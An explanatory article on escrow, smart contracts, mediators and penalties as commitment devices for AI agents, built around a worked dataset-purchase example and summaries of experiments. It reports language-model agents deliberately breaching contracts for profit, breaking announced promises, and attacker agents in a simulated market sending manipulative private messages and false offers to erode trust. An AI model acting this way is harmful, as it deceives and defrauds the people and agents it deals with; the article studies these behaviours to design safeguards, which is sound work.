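# Escrow, smart contracts and permission systems as commitment devices for AI agents

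## What makes a promise between AI agents binding

AI agents are programs, today mostly built on large language models, that act on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. They order goods, sell services, write and run code, and pay for what they use. When two agents deal with each other, at least one usually has to rely on something the other will do later. A commitment device is anything other than the agent's intentions that makes breaking a promise impossible or unprofitable. Examples include money that a third party holds until the work arrives, fines, and software that blocks a forbidden action before it runs. Most of the theory predates AI agents and comes from game theory, contract economics and the economics of law enforcement.

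### One job, four outcomes

Take a small job. A buyer's agent orders a cleaned dataset from a provider's agent. The buyer values the work at 150, the price is 100, and the work costs the provider 60. Each agent can keep its side of the agreement or breach it, which gives four outcomes (the buyer's gain first, then the provider's):

| | Buyer pays | Buyer does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Provider delivers | 50, 40 | 150, −60 |
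| Provider does not deliver | −100, 100 | 0, 0 |

The buyer gains 100 by not paying, whatever the provider does. It ends with 150 instead of 50 if the dataset arrives, and with 0 instead of −100 if it doesn't. The provider likewise gains 60 by not delivering, whether or not the buyer pays. So two agents that each pursue their own side's profit both breach and end with 0, missing out on a deal worth 90 in total.

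This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives conditions for a version with unequal payoffs, and the dataset job meets them: each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, and each prefers joint cooperation to joint defection. The same entry describes the dilemma as a trade in which two people each want the other's cap but would do better still by getting it and keeping their own. It concludes that any market has to overcome the dilemma or avoid it. Either agent could avoid a loss by declining the job, but declining also yields 0, so it recovers none of the 90.

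### Why saying it is not enough

Suppose the provider's agent writes, "I will deliver on Friday." Economists call this cheap talk: a message that costs nothing to send, binds nobody and can't be verified by the listener. Cheap talk is sometimes all that two parties need. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of two colleagues who want to eat together and can choose among several equally good restaurants. If one says, "I'm off to Eatery 2", the other can safely believe it. The speaker would want the listener to believe the message only if it were true, which Farrell and Rabin call self-signaling. The message is also self-committing, because once the listener believes it, the speaker has an incentive to go there.

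The provider's message fails both tests. A provider gains from being believed whether it plans to deliver or to keep the money, so the buyer can't use the message to tell which it plans to do. And if the buyer believes the message and pays, the provider still saves 60 by doing nothing. Farrell and Rabin reach the same conclusion about the Prisoner's Dilemma in general, where defection remains the better move whatever the players say.

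People do somewhat better than this in practice. Farrell and Rabin note that experimental subjects often behave as if they valued mutual cooperation for its own sake, which makes the dilemma more like the restaurant problem. It would be unwise to count on language models to do the same. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine models departed from a publicly announced action in 56.6% of scenarios, although the researchers had assigned those announcements.

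### When one side has to go first

The table treats the two choices as simultaneous, but in a real job one agent acts first and risks the other breaking its promise. If the provider delivers first, the buyer gets 50 by paying and 150 by not paying. If the buyer pays first, the provider gets 40 by delivering and 100 by not delivering. In both cases the second agent gains by breaking its promise, and the first agent can foresee this.

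A buyer can also exploit a provider without refusing to pay outright. Suppose the provider has already spent its 60 on a dataset in the buyer's private format, which no one else can use, and the buyer now offers 5 instead of 100. The provider accepts, because it loses 55 by accepting and 60 by refusing. A provider that foresees this won't start the work. Economists call this the hold-up problem. It arises when one side must make an investment that has value only within the relationship, and the other side can then renegotiate the price.

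Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, tested this on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. A seller could spend $8,000 to adapt a unit for one buyer, which raised its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. In one version, the buyer held an option to purchase at $15,000 and could not buy later if it let the option lapse. Sellers adapted the unit in all 288 of these games. The other versions had no contract, a nonbinding reference price, or an option that the buyer could let lapse and replace with its own offer. Sellers adapted in none of these 864 games. When the researchers separately asked buyers what they would pay for a unit already adapted, no buyer went above $1,000, so sellers had good reason not to adapt.

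In an earlier laboratory experiment with people, by Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz, the renegotiable option raised investment from 41.5% of pairs to 67.2%, perhaps because the contract price gave both sides a sense of what was fair. It had no effect between the two models, and removing the instruction to maximise profit changed no investment choice. These were single encounters with every payoff spelled out, and reputation might restore some of the lost protection. Still, the result is clear, and it shows that a contract with definite terms can fail to bind because the parties are free to replace it.

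Yao and colleagues also tried a contract under which the sale went through automatically at $15,000. Every buyer refused to sign, because a seller with a guaranteed price has no reason to adapt anything. A contract that binds only one side tempts the other to break its promise. In the dataset job, if payment is automatic and delivery is not, the provider takes the 100 and delivers nothing.

### Three ways to bind

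A device can remove the option to breach, make breach costly, or make one agent's action depend on the other's verified strategy.

The most direct way to make a promise binding is to remove the option of breaking it. If a program releases the payment and the dataset together or not at all, one side cannot perform without the other. The only payoffs left in the table are 50 and 40 or 0 and 0, and both agents prefer the first pair. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) argues for this approach with AI agents in particular. The law does not generally recognise an agent as a person that must answer for a breach, even where the people behind it are liable, and compensation cannot undo every harm. The proposed system therefore requires an agent to prove mathematically that an action respects the contract before the action can run.

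Preventing agents from breaking a promise also makes the agreement less flexible. Leskelä observes in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that automatic mechanisms are credible largely because they are simple, and that simple mechanisms cannot represent most of the contracts worth making. Automatic mechanisms also keep running when something unforeseen happens.

Penalizing breach leaves an agent free to keep or break its promise but changes the payoffs. Most human contracts work this way, and the approach handles surprises better than forcing delivery does. If the cost of the dataset jumped from 60 to 170, more than the buyer values it at, the two sides would be better off in total if the provider stopped work and paid compensation, which a device that forces delivery would prevent.

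The remaining approach changes the strategies themselves. The provider's agent replaces its promise to deliver with a commitment to deliver if and only if the buyer's program will pay. A buyer whose program doesn't pay now gets 0 instead of 150, so it does better by paying and getting 50. No third party has to hold money, and nobody has to collect a fine. But each side must verify the rule the other will actually follow, and Leskelä doubts that this will be easy for large learned systems, which may stay about as opaque to one another as human brains are. Verifying a short program that an agent hands over is much easier.

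### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty makes a promise binding if it meets a simple condition. Let g be what a party gains by breaching, and let F be everything it forfeits when found in breach, including any fine, deposit, payment it has to return, and future business. Let p be the chance that a breach leads to the forfeit, and q the chance that a party that kept its promise suffers the forfeit by mistake.

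A party that keeps its promise loses qF on average. A party that breaches gains g and loses pF on average. Keeping the promise is at least as good when −qF ≥ g − pF, which rearranges to

(p − q)F ≥ g.

The provider in the dataset job gains g = 60 by not delivering. If a provider that breaches loses the forfeit F 80% of the time and an honest one loses it 5% of the time, breaching raises the expected loss by 0.75 × F. This must be at least 60, so F must be at least 80. If breaches were always judged correctly, a forfeit of 60 would be enough. The buyer gains more by not paying, so at the same error rates its forfeit would have to be about 133.

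The reasoning goes back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and, in its modern form, to Gary Becker in 1968. *Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) surveys later work, including how mistakes in enforcement weaken deterrence. Missed breaches lower the expected penalty for breaking a promise, and wrongful penalties raise the expected penalty for keeping one. If an agent is as likely to be penalized for keeping a promise as for breaking it (p = q), no forfeit, however large, will deter a breach.

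Wrongful penalties also drive honest parties away, as Polinsky and Shavell point out. At F = 80 and q = 0.05, an honest provider expects to lose 4 of its 40 profit, which is tolerable. If detection falls to p = 0.10 with q unchanged, the forfeit has to rise to 1,200 to keep deterring. An honest provider then expects to lose 60 and turns the job down. For this provider, deterrence and participation are compatible only if p is at least two and a half times q, so a harsher penalty cannot always make up for poor evidence.

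Becker, by contrast, argues that an enforcer should set the fine as high as possible and economise on detection, because detection costs money and fines cost society little. The highest possible fine depends on what the party has to lose. Polinsky and Shavell would use fines up to the limit of a party's wealth before considering prison, but an agent cannot go to prison. If its account holds 50 and nobody can reach its principal, deterring it would require p − q to be 60/50 = 1.2, which is impossible even with a perfect judge. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, add that software agents can operate under many identities more easily than people can, so an agent may abandon the one that carries the penalty. This is a particular problem for private enforcement of contracts. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that private lawsuits suffice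 for most contracts because victims know who harmed them, but a victim harmed through a disposable account does not know who was behind it.

The prospect of future business could serve as the forfeit. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) lists repetition and reputation, along with arbitration and penalties, among the institutions that can make keeping a contract individually rational. This may well be enough for a provider with a steady stream of similar jobs. Leskelä objects that an agent may behave impeccably while the jobs are small, because its record is worth more than any one of them, and then breach when a large one arrives. A long record of resisting 60-point temptations is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would respond to a 60,000-point one.

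The condition also assumes that an agent works out the consequences of its choices. In the experiments of Yao and colleagues, Opus and Sol did so almost perfectly, but smaller models did not. In a game where the agent invested and then named the price, GPT-5.6 Luna gave up an average of $88,900 of the $137,000 it could have earned. That loss fell to $37,200 when the prompt stated how the other side would respond. A penalty will not deter an agent that fails to take it into account, so telling the agent the terms in plain words probably helps.

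### Four tests for any device

The arguments so far suggest four things to ask about any commitment device.

- What can it observe? A device can only react to what reaches it. A payment is easy to see, and the quality of a dataset often isn't. In the hold-up game the buyer could see whether the seller had adapted the unit but no court could verify it, which ruled out a price that depended on adaptation. Observation largely fixes p and q.
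- What does it control? A program may hold the 100 and have no power over the dataset. It may also control an agent's account but not the principal's, which caps F.
- Who can undo it? The parties themselves may be able to renegotiate, as the buyers did with the renegotiable option. An operator, meaning whoever runs an agent or the platform it runs on, may be able to change the rules or switch the device off. Sun and colleagues warn about trusted mediators, which can take bribes from one side to misreport what the other needs to know.
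- What does it cost? The whole job creates 90, of which the provider's share is 40. Fees, delays and locked-up money have to fit inside that.

Computing time often determines whether a device prevents defection or punishes it. Sun and colleagues contrast devices secured by cryptographic proof with "optimistic" ones, which let agents act, watch them, and penalise defection. In 2023, proving that a neural network the size of GPT-2 had run correctly multiplied its running time by 10 to 20, so most deployed systems used optimistic devices. These are reasonable for a stream of small jobs but work badly where a rare breach can pay a very large sum, because g then exceeds any forfeit set in advance. Sun and colleagues cite a $20 million loss from an exploit of this kind.

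Leskelä's somewhat different criteria are how wide a range of contracts a mechanism can handle and whether it depends on one particular design of AI system. The second matters most for agents that try to read each other's workings, whereas an escrow account works the same way whatever sort of agent pays into it.

### When both sides are copies of one model

Unlike human traders, AI agents are often copies of each other. The buyer's agent and the provider's agent may run on the same model, with the same weights. This may not be enough to make their promises binding, despite the argument that two copies should reason alike, and so either both keep the agreement or both breach it, and that both keeping it is better.

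Philosophers have argued for decades over whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about another's. Suppose the two agents make matching choices with probability r, and each does treat its choice as evidence. The buyer then expects 50r − 100(1 − r) from paying and 150(1 − r) from not paying, so paying is better once r exceeds five sixths. For the provider the threshold is four fifths. The counterargument is that the buyer's choice does not cause the provider's, so the buyer is 100 better off not paying, whatever the provider does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both positions still have committed defenders.

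In practice r may be well below what the word "copy" suggests. The two agents have different prompts, memories and principals, and in this job they face different decisions, since one chooses whether to pay and the other whether to work. Yao and colleagues included games in which Sol played Sol, and hold-up was just as complete as between different models. That is only weak evidence about copies, because neither agent learned which model it was facing. Leskelä suggests that agents with common modules could also find it easier to understand each other, and so to check each other. But a buyer's agent that knows the provider's model still doesn't know what the provider's principal told it to do.

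Ownership makes a bigger difference. If one company owns both copies, a fine of 80 that one pays to the other leaves the company no richer or poorer. The price cancels out too, so the company gains 90 if the work gets done and 0 if it doesn't. A penalty costs the company something only if the money goes to someone else. This matters most to outsiders, such as a third company that relies on the dataset and is reassured by the provider's deposit of 80. If a breach sends that deposit to another agent with the same owner, the true forfeit is zero and the condition (p − q)F ≥ g fails for any positive gain.

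## Experiments with language-model agents that sign contracts

Language-model agents sign contracts readily, and they often break them for profit when nothing enforces them. Sajja and colleagues measured how often this happens in ContractSim, a simulated supply business. In other experiments, the agents write contracts that a simulator enforces, and they end up better off in most of these experiments.

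### Contracts that nothing enforces

In the main version of ContractSim, a customer agent and a caterer agent have an 11-week contract. The customer pays in the odd weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients, cooks and delivers in the even ones, so the customer moves first and last. In most versions, ingredient prices vary, stock spoils and parts of orders go missing, and only the caterer sees this. The agents can't talk or renegotiate after agreeing to the contract. Each model is prompted to maximise its own gain.

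Pairs of models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. To find out whether models would keep a contract, Sajja and colleagues generated 180 of them and had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol carry them out against programmed counterparties. One program kept every term until the model broke one, and then stopped dealing. Another kept the contract whatever happened, and a third never paid or delivered. Including control games between two programs, there were 4,860 games. Against the program that cooperated for as long as the model did, the models were first to breach in 16 to 90% of games:

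| Games in which the model breached first | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| As customer | 27% | 44% | 90% |
| As caterer | 42% | 16% | 29% |

Sol typically paid on time until it had received all the food, and then withheld the final payment. The order of moves explains this well. A customer that skips an early payment loses the remaining deliveries, but after the last delivery its forfeit F is zero, so even certain detection can't deter it. The caterer is better constrained because one payment is still outstanding when it makes its last delivery, but that payment has to be large enough. In one game, an Opus caterer delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, and then deliberately stopped. Rearranging the schedule would only shift the problem, because one party always has to move last.

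Claude Opus 5.5 read the models' reasoning and classified 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, although 63 of Sol's breaches had no usable reasoning. On average, it classified 56% of the caterers' breaches as deliberate and most of the rest as planning failures, which made up two thirds of Gemini's caterer breaches. A penalty can deter deliberate breaches, but it does less to prevent those caused by poor planning, such as when a caterer intends to deliver but runs out of an ingredient.

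Breach remained common even when the contract was easy to keep, with a competent caterer having a 95% chance of fulfilling it. Changing the story made some difference. Sajja and colleagues retold one of the more uncertain versions as a deal for AI hosting, with the same structure and every sum multiplied by 1,000. Averaged over both roles and all counterparties, Opus breached first in 57% of the hosting games, up from 32% in the original version, and Sol in 70%, up from 58%.

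Two additions to the prompt sharply reduced the breach rate, to between 2.8 and 13.1%. The first was an instruction not to break the contract unilaterally, and to plan ahead so that the model would never be forced to. The second was a statement that the model was in a repeated game and might lose future contracts with the same counterparty if it breached. Advice to plan ahead had no significant effect without the prohibition.

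Such a prompt doesn't work as a commitment device, because the counterparty can't see it and the principal can delete it. The principal also has a reason to delete it, because the prompts reduced earnings. With them, models earned about as much as the honest program when they played the customer, and much less than it when they played the caterer. Without them, Sol finished with an average of 366 as the customer, against 344 for the honest program.

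### Contracts that move money between the parties

A side payment is a transfer between the parties that depends on what each of them does. It can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a game in which cooperation is the better choice for both. Take the payoffs that Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use for the dilemma:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
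| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each agent gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Now suppose that both sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator 2:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| A defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each agent now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, again whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 would make cooperating the better choice. The payment removes the defector's gain and covers the cooperator's loss. If the defector paid the 2 to an outsider instead, an agent that expected the other to defect would still get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so mutual defection could persist.

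The dataset job works the same way. If a party that breaches alone owes the other 110, each party does better by keeping its side of the deal, whatever the other does. If the provider delivers, the buyer gets 50 by paying and 40 by not paying. If the provider doesn't deliver, the buyer gets 10 by paying and 0 by not paying. The provider gets 40 by delivering and −10 by not delivering if the buyer pays, and 50 by delivering and 0 by not delivering if the buyer doesn't pay. Both agents have reason to sign, because each expects to make nothing without the contract. Both signatures matter because, as Tewolde and colleagues note, side payments that only one party promises do not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

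Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, prove a much more general result for games with many steps, in which the agents' actions determine their rewards and the situation they face next. Before play begins, one agent proposes a contract and any other agent can veto it. The contract assigns each agent a payment for every combination of situation and actions, and the agents' payments always sum to zero. It can also include a payment for signing. After signing, the agents can still act as they like, but the contract changes what they earn.

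If the agents can observe everything and choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of this game maximises their total reward. In such an equilibrium, no agent would gain by changing its strategy alone at any point in the game, which rules out empty threats. The set of contracts is rich enough if it allows transfers as large as R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest reward available in one step and γ is the weight agents give to the next step relative to the present one. This is the most an agent could earn over the whole game, so a contract can include very heavy penalties.

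The main idea of the proof is short. Let W be the largest total reward that the agents can achieve together, and let Vⱼ be what agent j would get without a contract. Agent j vetoes anything that gives it less than Vⱼ, so the proposer can get at most

W − Σ Vⱼ,

where the sum runs over all the other agents. The proposer can reach this limit with a contract that penalises every departure from the best joint plan and uses the signing payment to settle the shares. Any less efficient plan leaves less than W to divide, so the proposer chooses an efficient one.

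The proposer therefore takes the whole gain. In the dataset job, W is 90 and each side gets 0 without a contract. The effective price is 60 if the buyer's agent proposes, which just covers the provider's cost, and 150 if the provider's agent proposes. Christoffersen and colleagues accept that this is unfair in some settings, though it matters little for a fleet of robots with one owner.

Researchers also tested whether agents that learn by trial and error would find such contracts. In the game Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. An agent would never consent to an agreement that only obliged it to clean, but it does consent to a contract that pays it for each square of river it cleans. The payments are worthwhile for the agents that eat the apples because they gain more than they pay. Agents trained with a method designed for contracts did about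 as well in games like this as a single controller trained to maximise everyone's reward, and sometimes better.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that the contract can respond to every agent's actions, or at least to a resulting situation that reveals who departed from the plan. Agents also can't breach the contract in the ordinary sense. The transfer is part of the reward itself, so an agent that refuses to clean the river can't avoid the transfer it owes for refusing.

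### Mediators

In game theory, a mediator is a third party that acts for those who delegate to it, following a plan published in advance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator can plan to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. If the other agent delegates, an agent gets a payoff of 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by playing for itself. If the other agent plays for itself, delegating has the same result as defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than acting alone.

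The mediator needs control over the agents' actions, such as the power to send both the payment and the dataset, but mediation doesn't require the agents to pay each other. With that control, the mediator never has to decide who broke a promise, because an agent that has delegated to it can't break one.

### Comparing contracts with other mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts and mediators with repeated play and reputation in four games. These were the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player game about paying for a public good, a trust game in which one player invests and the other can share the returns, and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and whoever names the lower price earns a bonus at the other's expense. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each model was told to maximise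 its own points. Every combination of models played three times, making more than 50,000 decisions.

In the repeated version, the same agents had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. In the reputation versions, agents changed partners every round but could see a new partner's recent record. In the contract and mediator versions, each agent proposed a contract or mediator, all the agents voted, and each could still refuse the winning proposal.

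The simulator enforced the contracts, as it did in the board game and the marketplace described below. It made every payment that a contract called for, charged no fee and couldn't be bribed. It also had an accurate record of what each agent had done, except under one kind of contract in the board game, which relied on a model as judge. These results therefore measure how much enforcement is worth to agents that have it, but they don't show that anyone could provide it outside a simulation.

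The table below gives the agents' average payoff on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). The last column comes from a calculation in which models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps, as if users were switching to whichever agent earned them the most.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
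| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | not calculated |
| Reputation, with records of past partners too | 23% | not calculated |
| Mediators | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o still cooperated in about half of its choices, though rarely in the public goods game. GPT-4o disappeared under selection, so the payoff fell further.

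Contracts beat mediators mainly because the weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen, often failed to delegate to a mediator even after the agents had chosen one. Contracts are easier for them to use, because once everyone has accepted a contract, an agent only has to notice which action now has the higher payoff. The advantage disappears in the last column, where those two models have become rare. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group, which helps explain why contracts did so well even though some models drafted them badly.

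This ranking does not follow from the theory. Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediators, repeated play and the fuller kind of reputation can all support full cooperation in equilibrium, if repeated dealings are likely enough to continue. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because an agent gains nothing by accepting a contract it expects the others to reject. This guarantee of cooperation is weaker than the one Christoffersen and colleagues give for their own game, and the outcome depends on what the agents propose and accept.

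Payoffs also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning earned 114% of the full cooperative payoff, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%. Tewolde and colleagues attribute Claude's low payoff to its being too nice to agents that sometimes defected. A principal choosing an agent would care about that agent's own payoff at least as much as about the total.

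The reputation results cast doubt on whether the prospect of future business will keep agents honest. Repeated dealings with the same partner supported cooperation fairly well, but the effect fell by about half when partners changed and shrank further when agents saw more history. Models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. When they reasoned about reputation, they mentioned uncertainty about the other side's intentions unusually often. A few defectors may be enough to undermine a record-based system, because every later agent has to work out who was to blame.

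### Contracts in code and contracts in words

*CoopEval* gives the agents small games with every payoff listed. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer task, CT-Bench, in which the agents have to work out for themselves what to put in the contract. Two players cross a board of 16 squares, and entering a square costs a chip of that square's colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and both also have two green chips. A player that reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and one that doesn't earns nothing. On "mutually dependent" boards, each player needs exactly two chips from the other.

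Players can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but they can break these promises. Before play begins, they may also negotiate a contract that specifies which squares each will pay for. In the coded version, a model turns the agreement into a structured list, both players confirm it, and software moves the chips. A player that can't supply a promised chip scores zero. In the natural-language version, a judge model rereads the whole negotiation at every move, rather than using a list, and decides whether the agreement covers that move.

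The players were six models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Llama 4, each playing against a copy of itself. On mutually dependent boards, both players reached the goal in 61% of games with no contract, 79% with a coded contract and 46% with a natural-language contract.

A contract in words thus did worse than no contract, and bad judging was probably not the main reason. Only 3 of the 1,155 moves the judge approved were errors, although this count excludes moves it wrongly refused. The terms of the contract in words were no worse either. Under both kinds of contract, players covered about 1.3 squares for each other when each needed 2, so they still had to make further deals during play.

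Players proposed 1.4 further deals per game and accepted 0.7 under natural-language contracts, compared with 3.0 and 1.4 under coded contracts. Players who turned down a deal cited the existing contract as their reason 94% of the time with a natural-language contract and 74% with a coded one. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models relied too heavily on their existing agreement. A coded contract's explicit list may make it easier to see which squares are missing, while a long, friendly negotiation may give the impression that everything is settled. Even a perfectly enforced contract can leave both sides worse off if it is incomplete and stops them from looking for what it left out.

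How much a coded contract helps depends heavily on the partner. Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with Qwen-3-30B, which broke 94% of its promises when it played against itself. When GPT-4.1 moved first, a coded contract raised its average from 0 points to 54 and Qwen's from 8 to 47. With Haiku 4.5, which kept every promise it made to GPT-4.1, the coded contract lowered GPT-4.1's average from about 70 points to 60 and left Haiku's almost unchanged. GPT-4.1's average fell perhaps partly because it had been breaking between a fifth and a third of its promises to Haiku, and a coded contract made that harder.

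The effect of contracts also depended on bargaining power. On half of the 80 boards, one player could reach the goal alone and the other couldn't. On these boards, coded contracts raised the dependent player's average reward by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. The stronger player often accepted an even exchange of squares when it could have asked for more, which is cooperative but may not be what an agent's principal wants.

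Wyse and colleagues also tried a contract closer to the side payments described earlier, in which a player hands over up to 20 of its points if it finishes. Since a spare chip is worth only 5 points to its owner, a modest share should be enough to make helping worthwhile. But across all the boards, both players finished in 62% of games with this contract, barely more than the 60% without one. Promises to pay for particular squares remained unenforced, and where one player depended on the other, 39% of these contracts gave points to only one side. The models could agree on side payments, but they didn't reliably set them at a level that would change behaviour.

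### A marketplace with cheats in it

Contracts did worse still in a simulated market. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3 trade three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent can make only one of the goods. It loses 1 for each unit it makes and gains 3 for each unit of the other two goods it consumes. Agents barter, and an agent can cheat by taking the goods it is offered and keeping its own. A fifth of all stock spoils every round, so hoarding is unprofitable.

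After round 50, Ng and Shen began to add programs that always cheat. There were 4 of them at first, then 8, and finally 16 among 34 traders. The table gives the average total gain of the honest agents under each of eight sets of rules.

| Condition | What agents or the market can do | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A mediator carries out trades for agents that delegate to it | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents see reputation scores, drop partners and request new ones | 1,352 |
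| Governance | A regulator warns, fines and then suspends agents with suspicious records | 1,288 |
| Baseline | Agents only send messages | 1,209 |
| Contracting | Agents sign contracts with a penalty of 6 for breach, paid to the victim | 1,130 |
| Global reputation | Everyone sees a score based on each agent's past trades | 1,105 |
| Judicial | A victim pays 1 to complain; a guilty agent pays 5, of which the victim gets 3 | 852 |
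| Costly sanctions | An agent spends 1 to cost another agent 3 | 685 |

The baseline was more favourable to cooperation than the single games in *CoopEval*, because agents dealt repeatedly with the same neighbours and remembered how each had behaved. Messages and memory were enough to keep the market running, so a formal mechanism had to improve on a system that already worked.

Contracts made trading much more cumbersome in that system. Every trade under contract needed a proposal, a review, a signature and then delivery. Agents proposed 4,817 contracts, of which 723 were refused and 725 expired without an answer. The market completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 in the baseline. In *CoopEval*, by contrast, agents agreed on one contract for the whole game, and without it they would almost certainly have defected.

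Even with the penalty, agents broke 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due (21.3%). Some of these breaches may have come from the agents programmed to cheat, which no penalty can deter. A fixed penalty of 6 also stops deterring breach once a trade is large enough, because an agent's gain from keeping its goods grows with the quantity traded while the penalty stays the same.

The mediator avoided most of these problems. Delegating took one action and cost nothing, and when both sides delegated, neither could cheat. Agents used it for 58% of their trades, and Ng and Shen report no cheating in the trades that agents made directly. It was also the only mechanism under which honest agents' gains rose in every 50-round period, even as cheats came to make up nearly half of the market. Ng and Shen conclude that preventing a breach works better than punishing it afterwards. Their comparison only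 partly supports this, because the mediator was free and simple, unlike contracts and complaints. The mediator might have looked much less attractive with a fee of 1 per trade.

The rest of the ranking is tentative because Ng and Shen ran each condition only once and with one model. Contracting finished 7% below the baseline, which could easily be chance. The total with costly sanctions was 43% below that of a market without them, which is harder to dismiss as chance. Ng and Shen say that agents left the punishing to others, which would explain why sanctions didn't help, but not why the total was so much lower.

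Ng and Shen then attacked the mediated market with cheats that also ran on DeepSeek-V3, trying six versions of the attackers' prompt. The first prompt left honest agents 14% better off than they had been with the simple cheats, apparently because the attackers gave them more partners to trade with. A gain of that size from a planned attack is another reason to doubt small differences between single runs. The next four prompts reduced honest agents' gains by 2% to 7%.

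The sixth prompt was the most effective and reduced them by 13.3%. Attackers sent 1,099 private messages that began with a real trade, which the recipient could look up, and added a claim about motives, which it couldn't check. A typical message acknowledged that a partner had settled its last trade honestly, then claimed that the partner was saving its best offers for somebody else. The attackers also made 766 tempting offers that they didn't intend to honour. Between rounds 51 and 100, trade among honest agents fell by 28.5%. Honest agents still made a profit in every round, because any two that continued to trust each other enough to trade could complete the exchange safely through the mediator.

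All of these attacks worked by making agents less willing to trade with each other. The mediator was part of the simulation, and the attackers could not reach it. A real mediator would run on somebody's server, and an attacker could try to break into the server or bribe its owner.

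## Escrow and deposits

Neither agent in the dataset job wants to go first, because the one that goes second gains by breaking its promise. With escrow, the buyer gives its 100 to a third party, which pays the provider once the dataset arrives and otherwise returns the money. The third party can be a company or a smart contract, a program that holds money on a blockchain and moves it by fixed rules. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single computer can rewrite it.

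### The stages of an escrow

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard escrow contract for jobs between agents. Each job has an evaluator, who decides whether the provider has done the work. The job passes through five stages:

1. **Agreement.** The buyer names a provider, an evaluator and a deadline, and either side can propose a price. The buyer can still cancel. When it pays in, it states the price it expects, and the payment fails if the provider has just changed the figure.
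2. **Funding.** The 100 moves into the contract, and the buyer can't withdraw it before the deadline. If the evaluator is independent, the buyer can no longer take the dataset and refuse to pay, or offer 5 for it once the provider has spent its 60.
3. **Delivery.** The provider submits a reference to the work, such as a digital fingerprint of the file. It has received no money yet, so it can't keep the price and do nothing.
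4. **Evaluation.** Only the evaluator can accept or reject the work. This takes the decision away from the provider, which would gain by calling a missing dataset delivered.
5. **Release, refund or timeout.** Acceptance pays the provider and rejection refunds the buyer. After the deadline anyone can trigger a refund, even if the provider has already submitted its work.

The timeout therefore favours the buyer, which recovers its money if the provider or the evaluator disappears. But the standard also lets the buyer act as its own evaluator. The buyer can then take the dataset and either reject it or let the deadline pass, ending up with 150 while the provider loses 60. A provider that foresees this will turn down the job.

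*An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) uses the opposite default. If the buyer doesn't respond, the contract treats the item as delivered. This protects the seller, but a buyer whose agent crashes may pay for an item that never arrived.

If the evaluator's silence is accidental, the choice of default has little effect on deterrence. Suppose an independent evaluator fails to respond in 10% of jobs and otherwise judges correctly. If silence favours the buyer, a provider that breaches always loses the price (p = 1), and an honest one loses it 10% of the time (q = 0.1). If silence favours the provider, p falls to 0.9 and q to 0. The difference p − q is 0.9 either way. The default does change who bears the cost of the evaluator's failures. The first rule takes an average of 10 from an honest provider's profit of 40 and gives it to the buyer. If one side can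 cause the silence, the default should favour the other.

Deadlines also need to be long enough, because when they are too short, problems on the buyer's side can look like the provider's failures in the provider's public record. In the discussion of *ERC-8183*, a developer from CardZero, an early user of the standard, suggests that wallets refuse to fund any job with a deadline less than a day away.

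### The price as part of the forfeit

A forfeit F deters breach if (p − q)F is at least the gain from breaching. In an escrow, the provider forfeits the price P, which it hasn't yet received, and any deposit D that it put up itself. So

F = P + D.

In the dataset job, a provider that delivers expects 40 − q(100 + D), and one that doesn't expects 100 − p(100 + D). Delivering is at least as good when

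(p − q)(100 + D) ≥ 60.

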